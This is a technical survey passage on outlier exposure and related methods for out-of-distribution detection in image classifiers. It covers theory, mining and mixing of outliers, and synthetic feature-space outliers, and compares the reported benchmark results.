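### The ideal prediction

Suppose that a network could choose its prediction for every input separately and had unlimited data. Let $d_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of the familiar data at input $x$, roughly how often such inputs occur, and $d_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of the auxiliary outliers. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the true probability of class $i$ for a familiar input that looks like $x$. The contribution of $x$ to the outlier exposure objective is then

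$$-d_{\text{in}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\log p_i-\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\log p_i=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\log p_i,\qquad w_i=d_{\text{in}}\,\pi_i+\frac{\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}}{k}$$

The probabilities $p_i$ must add up to one. At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one class to another leaves the loss unchanged, which requires $w_i/p_i$ to be the same for every class. The ideal prediction is therefore

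$$p_i^*=\frac{d_{\text{in}}\,\pi_i+\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{1}{k}}{d_{\text{in}}+\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}}$$

This is a weighted average of the true class probabilities, with weight $d_{\text{in}}$, and the uniform distribution, with weight $\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result in slightly different notation.

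Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$, and an input whose true class is certain, where outliers are twice as dense as familiar data. The two weights are equal, because $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the ideal confidence is $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. It would be 0.96 if outliers were a tenth as dense as familiar data, and 0.18 if they were twenty times as dense.

Where neither dataset has any density, both weights are zero and the formula gives 0/0. If neither dataset contains anything like an emoji, two networks that agree on all the training data have the same loss even if one gives an emoji a confidence of 10% and the other 99%. A trained network's confidence on the emoji then depends on how it extrapolates, which depends on its architecture and the course of its training and can easily go wrong. Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence approaches one far from the data is based on the structure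 of ReLU networks, so it also applies to those trained with outlier exposure. However, real images have bounded pixel values and may never lie far enough from the data for the proof to matter.

Using random noise as outliers is not enough, even though uniform noise gives every possible image some outlier density. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, because $d_{\text{out}}$ is then the same everywhere, comparing the two densities amounts to ranking inputs by $d_{\text{in}}$ alone. Generative models such as PixelCNN++ estimate $d_{\text{in}}$, but PixelCNN++ assigned higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A network can also learn to distinguish photographs of trucks from noise without learning anything about photographs of other things.

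### Outlier exposure and binary classification

The simplest way to use auxiliary outliers is to ignore the class labels and train a binary classifier to distinguish familiar data from outliers. If the outliers have weight $\lambda$, its ideal estimate of the probability that $x$ is familiar is

$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{in}}(x)}{d_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,d_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several more elaborate methods estimate this same quantity. For a classifier with a reject class, one minus the ideal probability of that class is $r$. With the energy loss, the ideal energy is an average of the two margins:

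$$E^*=r\,m_{\text{in}}+(1-r)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, the negative energy rises from 5 to 23 as $r$ rises from 0 to 1. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so in the ideal case both methods detect outliers exactly as well as the binary classifier.

Outlier exposure is slightly different. From the ideal prediction, its softmax confidence is

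$$\max_i p_i^*=\frac{1}{k}+r\left(\max_i\pi_i-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

so it combines $r$ with how certain the class is. Suppose that a photograph fits two of ten classes equally well and has $r = 0.9$. Its ideal confidence is 0.46, which is below the 0.55 of the earlier example, where $r$ was only 0.5. Outlier exposure would reject the ambiguous photograph first, although it is much more likely to be familiar.

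Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as the auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for that side is uniform across countries, as is the training target for a poker chip. An ideal network trained with outlier exposure therefore gives the same output for the coin's common side and a poker chip, although a binary classifier could easily distinguish them.

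These equivalences assume that both datasets have densities, that the outliers cover the whole input space, and that training reaches the best possible prediction. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that real training may approach this ideal infinitely slowly, and that each method has its own biases during training. They therefore trained networks with each method, using the same architecture and schedule, and compared them at the threshold where each accepted 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five combinations of familiar data and outliers, an ordinary network accepted 60.8% of OOD images. Outlier exposure, the reject class and a binary classifier that shared its features with an ordinary classifier all accepted between 18.9% and 19.6%.

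The equivalence is somewhat discouraging for transfer. A binary classifier can use any cue that reliably separates its two training sets, even one unrelated to the classes. The outlier loss does not require a network to learn about its classes, so if a network trained with outlier exposure does, the cause must be the data, the labels or the network's own biases.

### How varied the outliers need to be

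Rejection can carry over to very different data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which consists mostly of natural photographs, and tested it on emojis and other icons. At a threshold that caught 95% of the icons, the share of house numbers wrongly rejected fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For photographed letters, it fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. The web-scraped collection may contain a few icons, and the ordinary classifier was already good at this task, but the results still show that the training outliers did not have to closely resemble the test data.

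The same group varied the number of outlier classes and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a larger area is better. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. The tests had one OOD input for every five familiar ones, so random scores would get an AUPR of about 17%.

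A CIFAR-10 classifier reached a mean AUPR of 78.5% with 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, so going beyond 30 classes barely helped. In the main experiments, which may have used slightly different test sets, the mean was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the outliers matters, not just their number. The CIFAR-100 experiment doesn't quite separate the two, since each class has 500 training images and 30 classes probably supplied three times as many images as 10. However, 50,000 tiny images had worked almost as well as the full supply, so the number of images seems to matter little beyond some point.

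When the roles were reversed, exposure to CIFAR-10 photographs hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of outliers. Ten outlier classes had been enough to help a CIFAR-10 classifier considerably, so the number of outlier classes can't fully explain this result. Perhaps ten classes are too few to surround a hundred. The cause may also be overlap between the datasets, since CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks. Under the ideal prediction, outliers that look like a familiar class also lower the confidence on that class.

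The outliers also have to vary in ways that matter for the task. *RODEO* (2025) compares a fixed set of ImageNet outliers with outliers adapted to each training set. For detectors trained on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet outliers scored 87.3 out of 100 and the adapted ones 87.4. On CT scans of the head, the ImageNet outliers scored 61.8 and the adapted ones 87.3. Although the ImageNet photographs span a huge range of objects, they were hardly more useful for the scans than Gaussian noise, which scored 59.0.

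### Class marks or a dataset signature

When outliers differ from the familiar data in some trivial way, networks seem to learn that difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. In their text experiments, unprocessed outlier sentences contained easy cues and produced weaker detectors. Making the sentences look more like the familiar text improved detection significantly. Once the cues were gone, the source of the outliers seemed to matter less. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

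A large, varied collection can also have a signature. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, about nine million photographs reduced to CIFAR size, as outliers for CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of each kind of OOD image that a network accepted when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The binary classifier in the last column is a separate network trained without the class labels.

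| OOD images | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, not used in training | 63.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Faces of celebrities | 76.0 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4 | 42.3 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 83.8 |

The binary classifier rejected every new image from OpenImages but accepted 84% of CIFAR-100 images, far more than the ordinary network did. It had evidently learned something that separates CIFAR-10 from OpenImages but not from CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR collections come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so they probably share a look that has little to do with the objects pictured. When CIFAR-100 was the training set instead, the binary classifier accepted 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than guessing.

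Outlier exposure did better than the binary classifier on CIFAR-100 images, probably because its score includes how certain the network is of the class. But it improved on the ordinary network by only six points there, compared with 60 points on OpenImages. The gain on 80 Million Tiny Images was also small, at 11 points, even though that collection is about as varied as OpenImages. Some of its images show cats or ships, which a detector should accept. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, outlier exposure did slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images, accepting 84.6% of them compared with 80.6%.

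Class labels can help counter a signature. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the binary classifier and an ordinary classifier as one network with shared features, the share of CIFAR-100 images that the binary part accepted fell from 83.8% to 77.5%. Combining its output with the class confidence reduced the share to 58.8%. An ordinary network accepted 60.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the class confidence and very little from the outliers.

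### Unfamiliar inputs that share the marks

A network trained only on its own classes may lack the features needed to reject a new one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training doesn't encourage a classifier to learn features it doesn't need for its own classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network hadn't needed to distinguish cats from dogs during training, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A detector that measures distances between features got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

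Outlier exposure partly answers this objection, because dogs among the outliers push the network to learn the difference, but Li and colleagues still count it among the remedies that don't solve the basic problem. They also report that the most useful features differ from one kind of OOD data to another. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, they identified the directions in feature space that were best for detecting one set of new object classes. Keeping only those directions improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Their networks were trained without outliers, so the result doesn't directly measure what networks learn from outlier exposure, but it suggests that learning to reject one kind of outlier could mean relying on the wrong features for another.

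This may be why outlier exposure helped so little in 2018 on images that resemble the familiar data. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUPR on CIFAR-10 images even fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave difficult outliers more weight during training. Detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on noise, so training on close outliers is not enough for detecting distant ones.

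Standard tests may even make unfamiliar inputs look easier to detect than they are. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a generative network to produce near-OOD images, rewarding it for images that looked like the training photographs and made a group of classifiers disagree. Detectors that did very well on the usual test sets did consistently worse on these images. Disagreement among classifiers is only a proxy for belonging to no class, so some of the images may just be hard to classify. The detectors tested were ensembles and pretrained transformers, but outlier exposure would have the same difficulty, because an image with most of a familiar class's features gives the network little basis for rejecting it.

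### When detection can be learned at all

A more general question is whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in several settings none can. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines learnability over a collection of possible situations, each with its own familiar data, OOD data and share of OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, trained on enough familiar examples and no OOD data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every situation.

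If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable. When the same input can be either familiar or OOD, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples. Even without this overlap, learning can fail if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity. For standard neural networks in the no-overlap setting, Fang and colleagues prove that a suitable architecture makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. But the guarantee has little practical value, because a detector could satisfy the definition by accepting only images in its training set. Such a detector would reject new photographs of dogs until it had been trained on nearly every possible one.

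OOD inputs are easier to detect when they are far from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable, under suitable conditions on the detectors and the input space, if a minimum gap separates all familiar inputs from all OOD inputs. They leave near-OOD detection as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that if the size of the gap is known, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and never accept an OOD input. With enough examples, these accepted regions cover nearly all the familiar data.

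Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever some detector in a reasonably simple family is perfect. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner cannot tell from any finite set of familiar numbers which one to reject. More generally, if the only assumption is that familiar and OOD data do not overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs. With 10% OOD inputs, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything.

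Garov and Chaudhuri's results are more hopeful for smooth data. If the density of the familiar data changes gradually, with a known limit on how fast, and the familiar data do not overlap the OOD data, detection is learnable even without a gap between the two. The density must fall to zero at the border between them, so the detector can reject everything near the border while rejecting few familiar inputs. Some of these guarantees are weak because the number of examples needed may depend on the particular data, with no limit known in advance. Such a limit exists if the familiar data also lie within a region of known size. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical methods work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

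Neither group's theory covers outlier exposure, but the reasoning behind the impossibility results seems to extend to it. Two situations can have the same familiar data and auxiliary outliers but different unfamiliar inputs after training. Because the training data are identical, no algorithm can adapt to the difference. The main theorems in more recent work on outlier exposure, by Wan and colleagues (2026), assume transfer instead of explaining it, because they use one OOD distribution for both the training outliers and the unfamiliar inputs in use.

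## Choosing, mixing and inventing outliers

Researchers have no theorem for predicting which auxiliary outliers will train a network to reject other kinds of data, so they have looked for better ones mostly by experiment. A large random collection is flawed because many of its images soon stop contributing to training, few closely resemble the trained classes, and some belong to those classes. For the many tasks that have no such collection, researchers have tried to make outliers from the training data.

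### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The outliers used for the CIFAR results of 2018 are no longer available. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that 80 Million Tiny Images contained offensive pictures and used slurs as labels. The dataset's creators withdrew it the same year and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They considered it too large to check by hand, and its 32-by-32-pixel images are often hard for people to recognise.

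Much of the later work on CIFAR uses 300K Random Images, a small subset of the withdrawn collection. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) is one example. Other papers use Tiny ImageNet, including *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Judging by the 2018 experiments, having fewer outliers probably hurts detection only slightly. The choice of replacement matters more, because Tiny ImageNet is also a common test set, and a detector trained on one part of it has an advantage when tested on the rest.

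### Outliers the network already rejects

With ten classes, the uniform-target loss lowers an outlier's top logit with a gradient equal to its top probability minus 0.1. The gradient is 0.80 for an outlier with a confidence of 0.90, but only 0.02 for one that the network has already brought down to 0.12. After a while, most outliers in a random batch therefore contribute almost nothing to training, so outlier mining selects those that still have high confidence.

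ATOM, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a classifier with a reject class. Before each epoch it draws a large random pool of outliers, runs the current network on them and sorts them by the probability of the reject class. It then trains on a block from the low end of the list, where the network is most inclined to accept the outliers. A setting lets it skip a fraction of the very hardest. (ATOM also alters the outliers adversarially, which is a separate idea.)

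POEM (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) chooses outliers near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data, and allows for uncertainty about where that boundary is. It fits a Bayesian linear model that separates the two kinds of data by their features. In each round, it draws one set of weights $w$ from the model's posterior distribution and trains on the outliers $x'$ with the smallest $|w^{\top}h(x')|$, where $h(x')$ is the feature vector of $x'$. It then updates the model with the new features. Because the weights are drawn at random, the boundary and the selected outliers vary from round to round.

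Mining can easily go wrong if the collection contains familiar images, because the network accepts those most readily. Fukuda and Aizawa tested a related method, background resampling, which gives hard outliers more weight. Half of their 50,000 outliers were really CIFAR photographs. In tests with house numbers, textures and scenes, resampling barely changed the FPR95 of outlier exposure, which went from 8.97% to 8.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.56% to 54.97% on CIFAR-100.

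### Filling the gap by mixing

A collection of everyday photographs may contain nothing between a familiar bird and an unrelated street scene, whereas a new species of bird lies very close to the familiar ones. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), introduced by Jingyang Zhang, Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues in 2023, fills this gap with blends. It takes a labelled image $x$, an outlier $x'$ and a random share $a$ between 0 and 1, and trains on

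$$\tilde x = a\,x+(1-a)\,x',\qquad \tilde y = a\,y+(1-a)\,U$$

where $y$ gives all the probability to the correct class and $U$ is uniform. With ten classes and $a = 0.7$, the target is 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. The network should thus lose confidence gradually as a picture moves away from its class. The blends look like double exposures, however, and a photograph of a new species does not, so it is an open question whether this lesson carries over.

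MixOE's advantage over plain outlier exposure depends on the task. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, trained classifiers on some models of car and tested them on others. MixOE, with photographs of scenes as its outliers, reached an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 85.6% for plain outlier exposure. Its gain therefore extended to unfamiliar inputs quite unlike the outliers it started from. On aircraft, MixOE was less than one point ahead. On CIFAR-100, tested with far-OOD data such as digits and textures, it scored 74.9% against 86.8% for plain outlier exposure. It also trailed on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, at 88.6% against 94.1%, according to Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) in *BootOOD*.

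*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) mixes the logits of the two images instead of their pixels, and trains the mixed logits toward the same target $\tilde y$. This also restrains confidence on familiar images. Suppose an outlier's ten logits are all equal. An even mixture should give the familiar image's class a probability of 55%, which requires a lead of $\log 11$, or 2.4, over the other logits. Because mixing halves the familiar image's lead, that lead should be 4.8, and any larger lead makes the mixture too confident.

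They add a second loss, the distance between the mixed logits and the logits that the network produces for the blended picture:

$$\lVert a\,f(x)+(1-a)\,f(x')-f(\tilde x)\rVert_2$$

This consistency loss appears to be the important part. The table shows FPR95, in percent, at the usual setting for the random shares. The unfamiliar data are species or aircraft types left out of training.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
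|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Logit mixing | 12.8 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| MixOE with consistency | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Logit mixing with consistency | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Logit mixing alone is worse than MixOE on all three datasets, but with the consistency loss the two are about equally good. The loss also shrinks the logits generally, which may be why accuracy on birds fell from 84.9% with MixOE to 79.6% when the loss was added.

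Shinohara and colleagues removed birds, aircraft and butterflies from the web images they used as outliers, so the AUROCs at this setting, all above 97%, suggest strong transfer to near-OOD data. However, Regmi measured 83.5% for MixOE on aircraft types left out of training. The splits and outliers differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the higher figures.

### Extrapolating from the outliers

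Diversified Outlier Exposure (DivOE), by Zhu, Geng and colleagues (2023), makes new outliers by altering those in the collection. For part of each batch, it changes the pixels in several small steps that increase the outlier loss, which makes the network more confident about the altered image. It then trains the network to be unsure about both the altered and the unaltered outliers. Unlike mining, which can only select existing images, this extrapolation can create images that the network currently handles poorly.

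Fukuda and Aizawa also tried DivOE on their half-contaminated collection. FPR95 rose from 8.97% to 9.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.56% to 56.90% on CIFAR-100. Extrapolating from a photograph of a truck mislabelled as an outlier probably just produces a more convincing image of a truck, to which the network then learns to assign low confidence. The result shows that DivOE depends on clean outliers, but it is not evidence against using the method with them.

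### Outlier sets that contain familiar classes

Training images that get mixed in with the outliers do more damage than their share of the set suggests. A CIFAR-10 photograph that the network classifies with a confidence of 0.999 produces a gradient of 0.899 on its top logit when it is treated as an outlier, which is close to the maximum. A typical real outlier produces a smaller gradient because the network is less confident about it from the start.

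WOODS, by Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), trains the detector to reject as much of the mixed collection as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of the labelled images, such as 5%, and still classifying them well. Suppose 90% of the collection is familiar. A detector that rejected the whole collection would also reject the labelled images, which look like the familiar ones, and so exceed the 5% limit. The best detector within the limit rejects the outliers and about 5% of the familiar images.

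Fukuda and Aizawa change the loss instead. Their method, TaylorOE, starts from the series

$$-\log p=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

and keeps only the first $t$ terms. (The paper prints $n!$ in place of $n$, but the factorial series has a different sum, and its 20th and later terms would be far too small to cause the differences between settings that the experiments found.) The full outlier loss becomes enormous when some class has a probability near zero, whereas the shortened sum stays finite. Differentiating it gives the gradient for logit $j$:

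$$\frac{1}{k}\Big(p_j\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i-a_j\Big),\qquad a_i=1-(1-p_i)^t$$

If every $a_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary gradient, $p_j - 1/k$. With a finite $t$, classes with tiny probabilities drop out because their $a_i$ is close to zero.

With ten classes and $t = 30$, a familiar photograph hidden among the outliers might have probabilities of 0.9991 for one class and 0.0001 for each of the rest. The pull on its top logit falls from 0.899 to 0.003. For an outlier with probabilities of 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the rest, the pull falls only from 0.45 to 0.34. The network therefore keeps learning from the uncertain outlier but learns almost nothing from the photograph. It would learn just as little from a real outlier classified with the same confidence, which is the kind that mining looks for, because a method that uses only the network's confidence cannot distinguish a hard outlier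 from a familiar image.

For the comparison, Fukuda and Aizawa used half of the CIFAR training photographs as labelled data and mixed the other half into the outliers. These are the average FPR95 figures, in percent, with energy as the score:

| Familiar data | Real outliers in the collection | No outliers used | OE | WOODS | TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.4 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 11.4 |
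| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 33.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 33.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 74.7 | 82.3 | 65.9 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 74.7 | 57.8 | 48.0 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 74.7 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 41.5 |

Plain outlier exposure is surprisingly robust on CIFAR-10. When 95% of the outlier collection is familiar, it still helps slightly there, but it does more harm than good on CIFAR-100. The outliers are random web images and the test sets contain house numbers, textures and scenes, so the gains extend to other kinds of data, although none of the test sets is near-OOD. With 5% real outliers, TaylorOE cut the FPR95 for house numbers from 28.4% to 15.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 93.4% to 83.6% on CIFAR-100.

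The number of terms needs tuning. In one test on CIFAR-10, 20 terms worked best with 10% real outliers and 30 with 50%. CIFAR-100 needed 300, the largest number tested, because spreading probability over a hundred classes gives each class a small share even for real outliers.

Peng and colleagues explicitly sort the unlabelled images into three groups. They first train the network for 30 epochs on the labelled images alone and record the negative energies of those images. On CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image above the 90th percentile of these values counts as familiar and gets the network's predicted class as its label. An image below the 30th percentile counts as an outlier, and they leave the images in between out of training. They repeat the sorting every epoch, then retrain the network from scratch with the final selection. A further loss groups the features of each class together and treats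 all outliers as one additional group.

The thresholds seem to let surprisingly many images into the outlier group. By definition, 30% of the labelled images fell below the lower threshold when it was set, so many hidden familiar images must fall below it too, at least at first. Even so, without the discarded group, the share of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.1% to 20.5%, although AUROC fell by less than a point. Plain outlier exposure, which treated all of Tiny ImageNet as outliers, accepted 50.5%, and a network trained without outliers accepted 46.0%.

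Most of these figures are averages over six test sets, one of which is Tiny ImageNet, the source of the training outliers, so they cannot show how much of the gain carries over to other datasets. A separate test on CIFAR-10 is somewhat reassuring, with an AUROC of 99.9% on house numbers and 99.1% on celebrity faces, but it does not include a comparison with outlier exposure.

### How few outliers can suffice

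A detector sometimes needs few outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues studied one-class tasks, in which a single ImageNet class is normal and a detector should reject all others. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to distinguish the normal class from 64 random natural images, and it outperformed the best specialised methods of the time. They attribute this to images containing information at many scales, which lets the network learn a lot about what other pictures look like from even a few examples.

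Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues went further in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), reaching a mean AUROC of 79.3% on the same kind of task with a single well-chosen outlier. People building a detector can't know in advance which image will work, so this is closer to a best case than a typical result.

These results concern cases where the normal data are narrow and the unfamiliar data are plainly different. If the normal data span many classes, a handful of outlier images is no longer enough to separate them from everything else, and the detector needs a larger and more varied set. This limit nearly always applies to classifiers with ten or a hundred classes. Random photographs are also little help in detecting subtle manufacturing defects. A scratched bottle looks far more like an intact bottle than like any natural image, so a network can separate bottles from natural images without learning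 to notice scratches.

### Outliers from noise and from a GAN

Synthetic outliers would remove the need to collect real ones. The simplest attempt, adding noise to photographs, failed in 2018 because the network memorised the noise. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had proposed a more sophisticated method using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also rewarded the generator when the classifier's predictions for its images were close to uniform. These two aims conflict, since the images should look like training data yet fit no class, and the compromise should lie near the edge of the familiar data. Meanwhile, the classifier is trained to make uncertain predictions for the generated images.

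Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Lee's code, which generates outliers, and got a mean AUROC of 89.6%. Adding outlier exposure with real images raised it to 97.2%. The test data came from neither the generator nor the real outlier images, so in these 2018 experiments a varied collection of real images generalized better than generated ones. One likely reason is that a generator trained on CIFAR-10 can only recombine what CIFAR-10 contains.

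### Virtual outliers in feature space

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), gives up on producing images. It makes outliers directly as feature vectors of perhaps 128 numbers. The procedure runs during ordinary training:

1. The network trains on labelled images for a while, and a buffer stores the most recent feature vectors of each class.
2. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, with a mean for the class and a covariance matrix that all classes share.
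3. It draws many random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps only the least likely ones. These are the virtual outliers.
4. The last layer computes logits for them, and from the logits their energy $E$, in the same way as for real images.
5. A small learned function $\phi$ turns the energy into a single number, and a logistic loss trains this number to be high for familiar images and low for virtual outliers:

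$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{virtual}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E)})\big]$$

6. The training program adds this loss, with a weight, to the cross-entropy, updates the network and replaces the oldest vectors in the buffer.

In 128 dimensions, a typical draw from a Gaussian is about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in 128 directions add up. A virtual outlier, the least likely of 10,000 draws, is about 14 away. It is therefore only about a quarter farther out than an ordinary familiar image, in a random direction. If the features of a class are not Gaussian, such a point may lie inside the class or where no image's features fall.

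A virtual outlier is also not computed from an image, so its part of the loss directly trains only the last layer and $\phi$. The earlier layers learn only from the familiar images. Virtual outliers can therefore do little to help a network separate dogs from cats if its features for the two overlap.

VOS did help in object detection. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) lists results for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and tested on objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages. VOS had AUROCs of 88.7% on MS-COCO and 85.2% on OpenImages. GAN outliers gave 83.7% and 82.7%, no better than the energy score on a detector trained without outliers. Both test sets are real photographs, so the gain from training on invented vectors carried over to real images.

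The evidence for VOS is weaker in image classification. In Regmi's comparison, VOS reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.6% and 80.8% for an ordinary network with the energy score. On new types of car and aircraft, VOS was about 0.4 points worse than the ordinary network.

Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS), by Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), drops the Gaussian assumption. It selects familiar feature vectors that are far from their nearest neighbours, which suggests that they lie at the edge of the data. It then adds random noise to them and keeps the results that are farthest from any familiar vector. In the same comparison, NPOS scored 1.5 points higher than VOS on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points higher on CIFAR-100. On new types of car, however, its AUROC was 56.0%, barely better than guessing, compared with 86.4% for VOS. NPOS also trains its features differently,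 so the outliers may not be the cause of the low score.

### Directions in which familiar data hardly vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki choose the direction of a virtual outlier more deliberately. Their method, GCOS, finds the directions that together account for at least 90% of the variation within a class and uses the remaining ones, in which familiar features hardly vary. It starts at the class mean $\mu$ and moves a distance $\alpha$ along such a direction $v$, to $\mu+\alpha v$. It sets the distance with familiar images held out for calibration. The outlier must be stranger than 95% of them but no stranger than the top 1%, as measured by Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation in units of the usual variation in its direction. A loss then pushes the energies of outliers and familiar images apart by a margin. (The printed formula for this loss lacks a minus sign and would push them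 the wrong way.)

If the features were Gaussian with 128 dimensions, the 95% limit would be about 12.5 standard deviations from the mean. A familiar image at that distance deviates across all the directions, whereas GCOS puts the whole deviation into one and leaves the other 127 at their average. Real unfamiliar images may or may not produce features like this.

Karzanov and Detyniecki report an average AUROC of 93.5% for GCOS over four tasks, compared with 86.2% for VOS. The largest difference was on photographs of manufactured objects, with defective ones as the unfamiliar data, where GCOS had 95.6% and VOS 80.4%. Training without outliers gave 94.9% on that task, so GCOS improved detection only slightly and VOS made it much worse. Two of the four tasks have no new classes. One is the task with defective objects, and the other uses familiar digits in unusual colours, which is a covariate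 shift.

The headline figures for GCOS are also somewhat high. Over five runs with different random seeds, its mean AUROC was 92.9% on the coloured digits and 97.4% on new breeds of dog, compared with headline figures of 99.5% and 99.6%. Both means are below the figures for VOS in the main comparison, 94.7% and 99.3%. On eye diseases the mean was 76.6%, still six points ahead of VOS. GCOS had no advantage on far-OOD data. The two methods tied at 90.8% on CIFAR-10, averaged over four test sets, and VOS was ahead on CIFAR-100 by 80.8% to 78.5%.

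### Outliers between the classes

BootOOD, by Wang and colleagues, puts its outliers between the trained classes, on the theory that near-OOD images lie there. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means lie at equal distances $m$ from a common centre. BootOOD trains until this pattern appears and then mixes the features of two images from different classes. A mixture of two class means, with shares $a$ and $1-a$, lies closer to the centre than either of them:

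$$\lVert\text{mixture}\rVert^2=m^2\Big[1-2a(1-a)\Big(1+\frac{1}{k-1}\Big)\Big]$$

With ten classes, an even mixture lies at two thirds of the usual distance from the centre. An auxiliary output learns to assign the mixtures to several shells inside the radius of familiar inputs, and a further loss turns them away from the directions of the known classes. After training, BootOOD discards the auxiliary output and uses an ordinary detection score. Puzzlingly, the algorithm as printed rescales each mixture to length one before measuring its distance from the centre, which removes the shortening that the argument relies on.

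On CIFAR-10, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 92.4% on near-OOD data, compared with 86.7% for VOS and 94.1% for outlier exposure with real images. On far-OOD data it reached 96.3%, slightly above the 95.7% for outlier exposure, so its gain extends beyond images between the classes. Wang and colleagues made outliers by shuffling features in blocks, and these tended to help more with far-OOD than with near-OOD data, which suggests that the kind of outlier affects what a network learns to reject.

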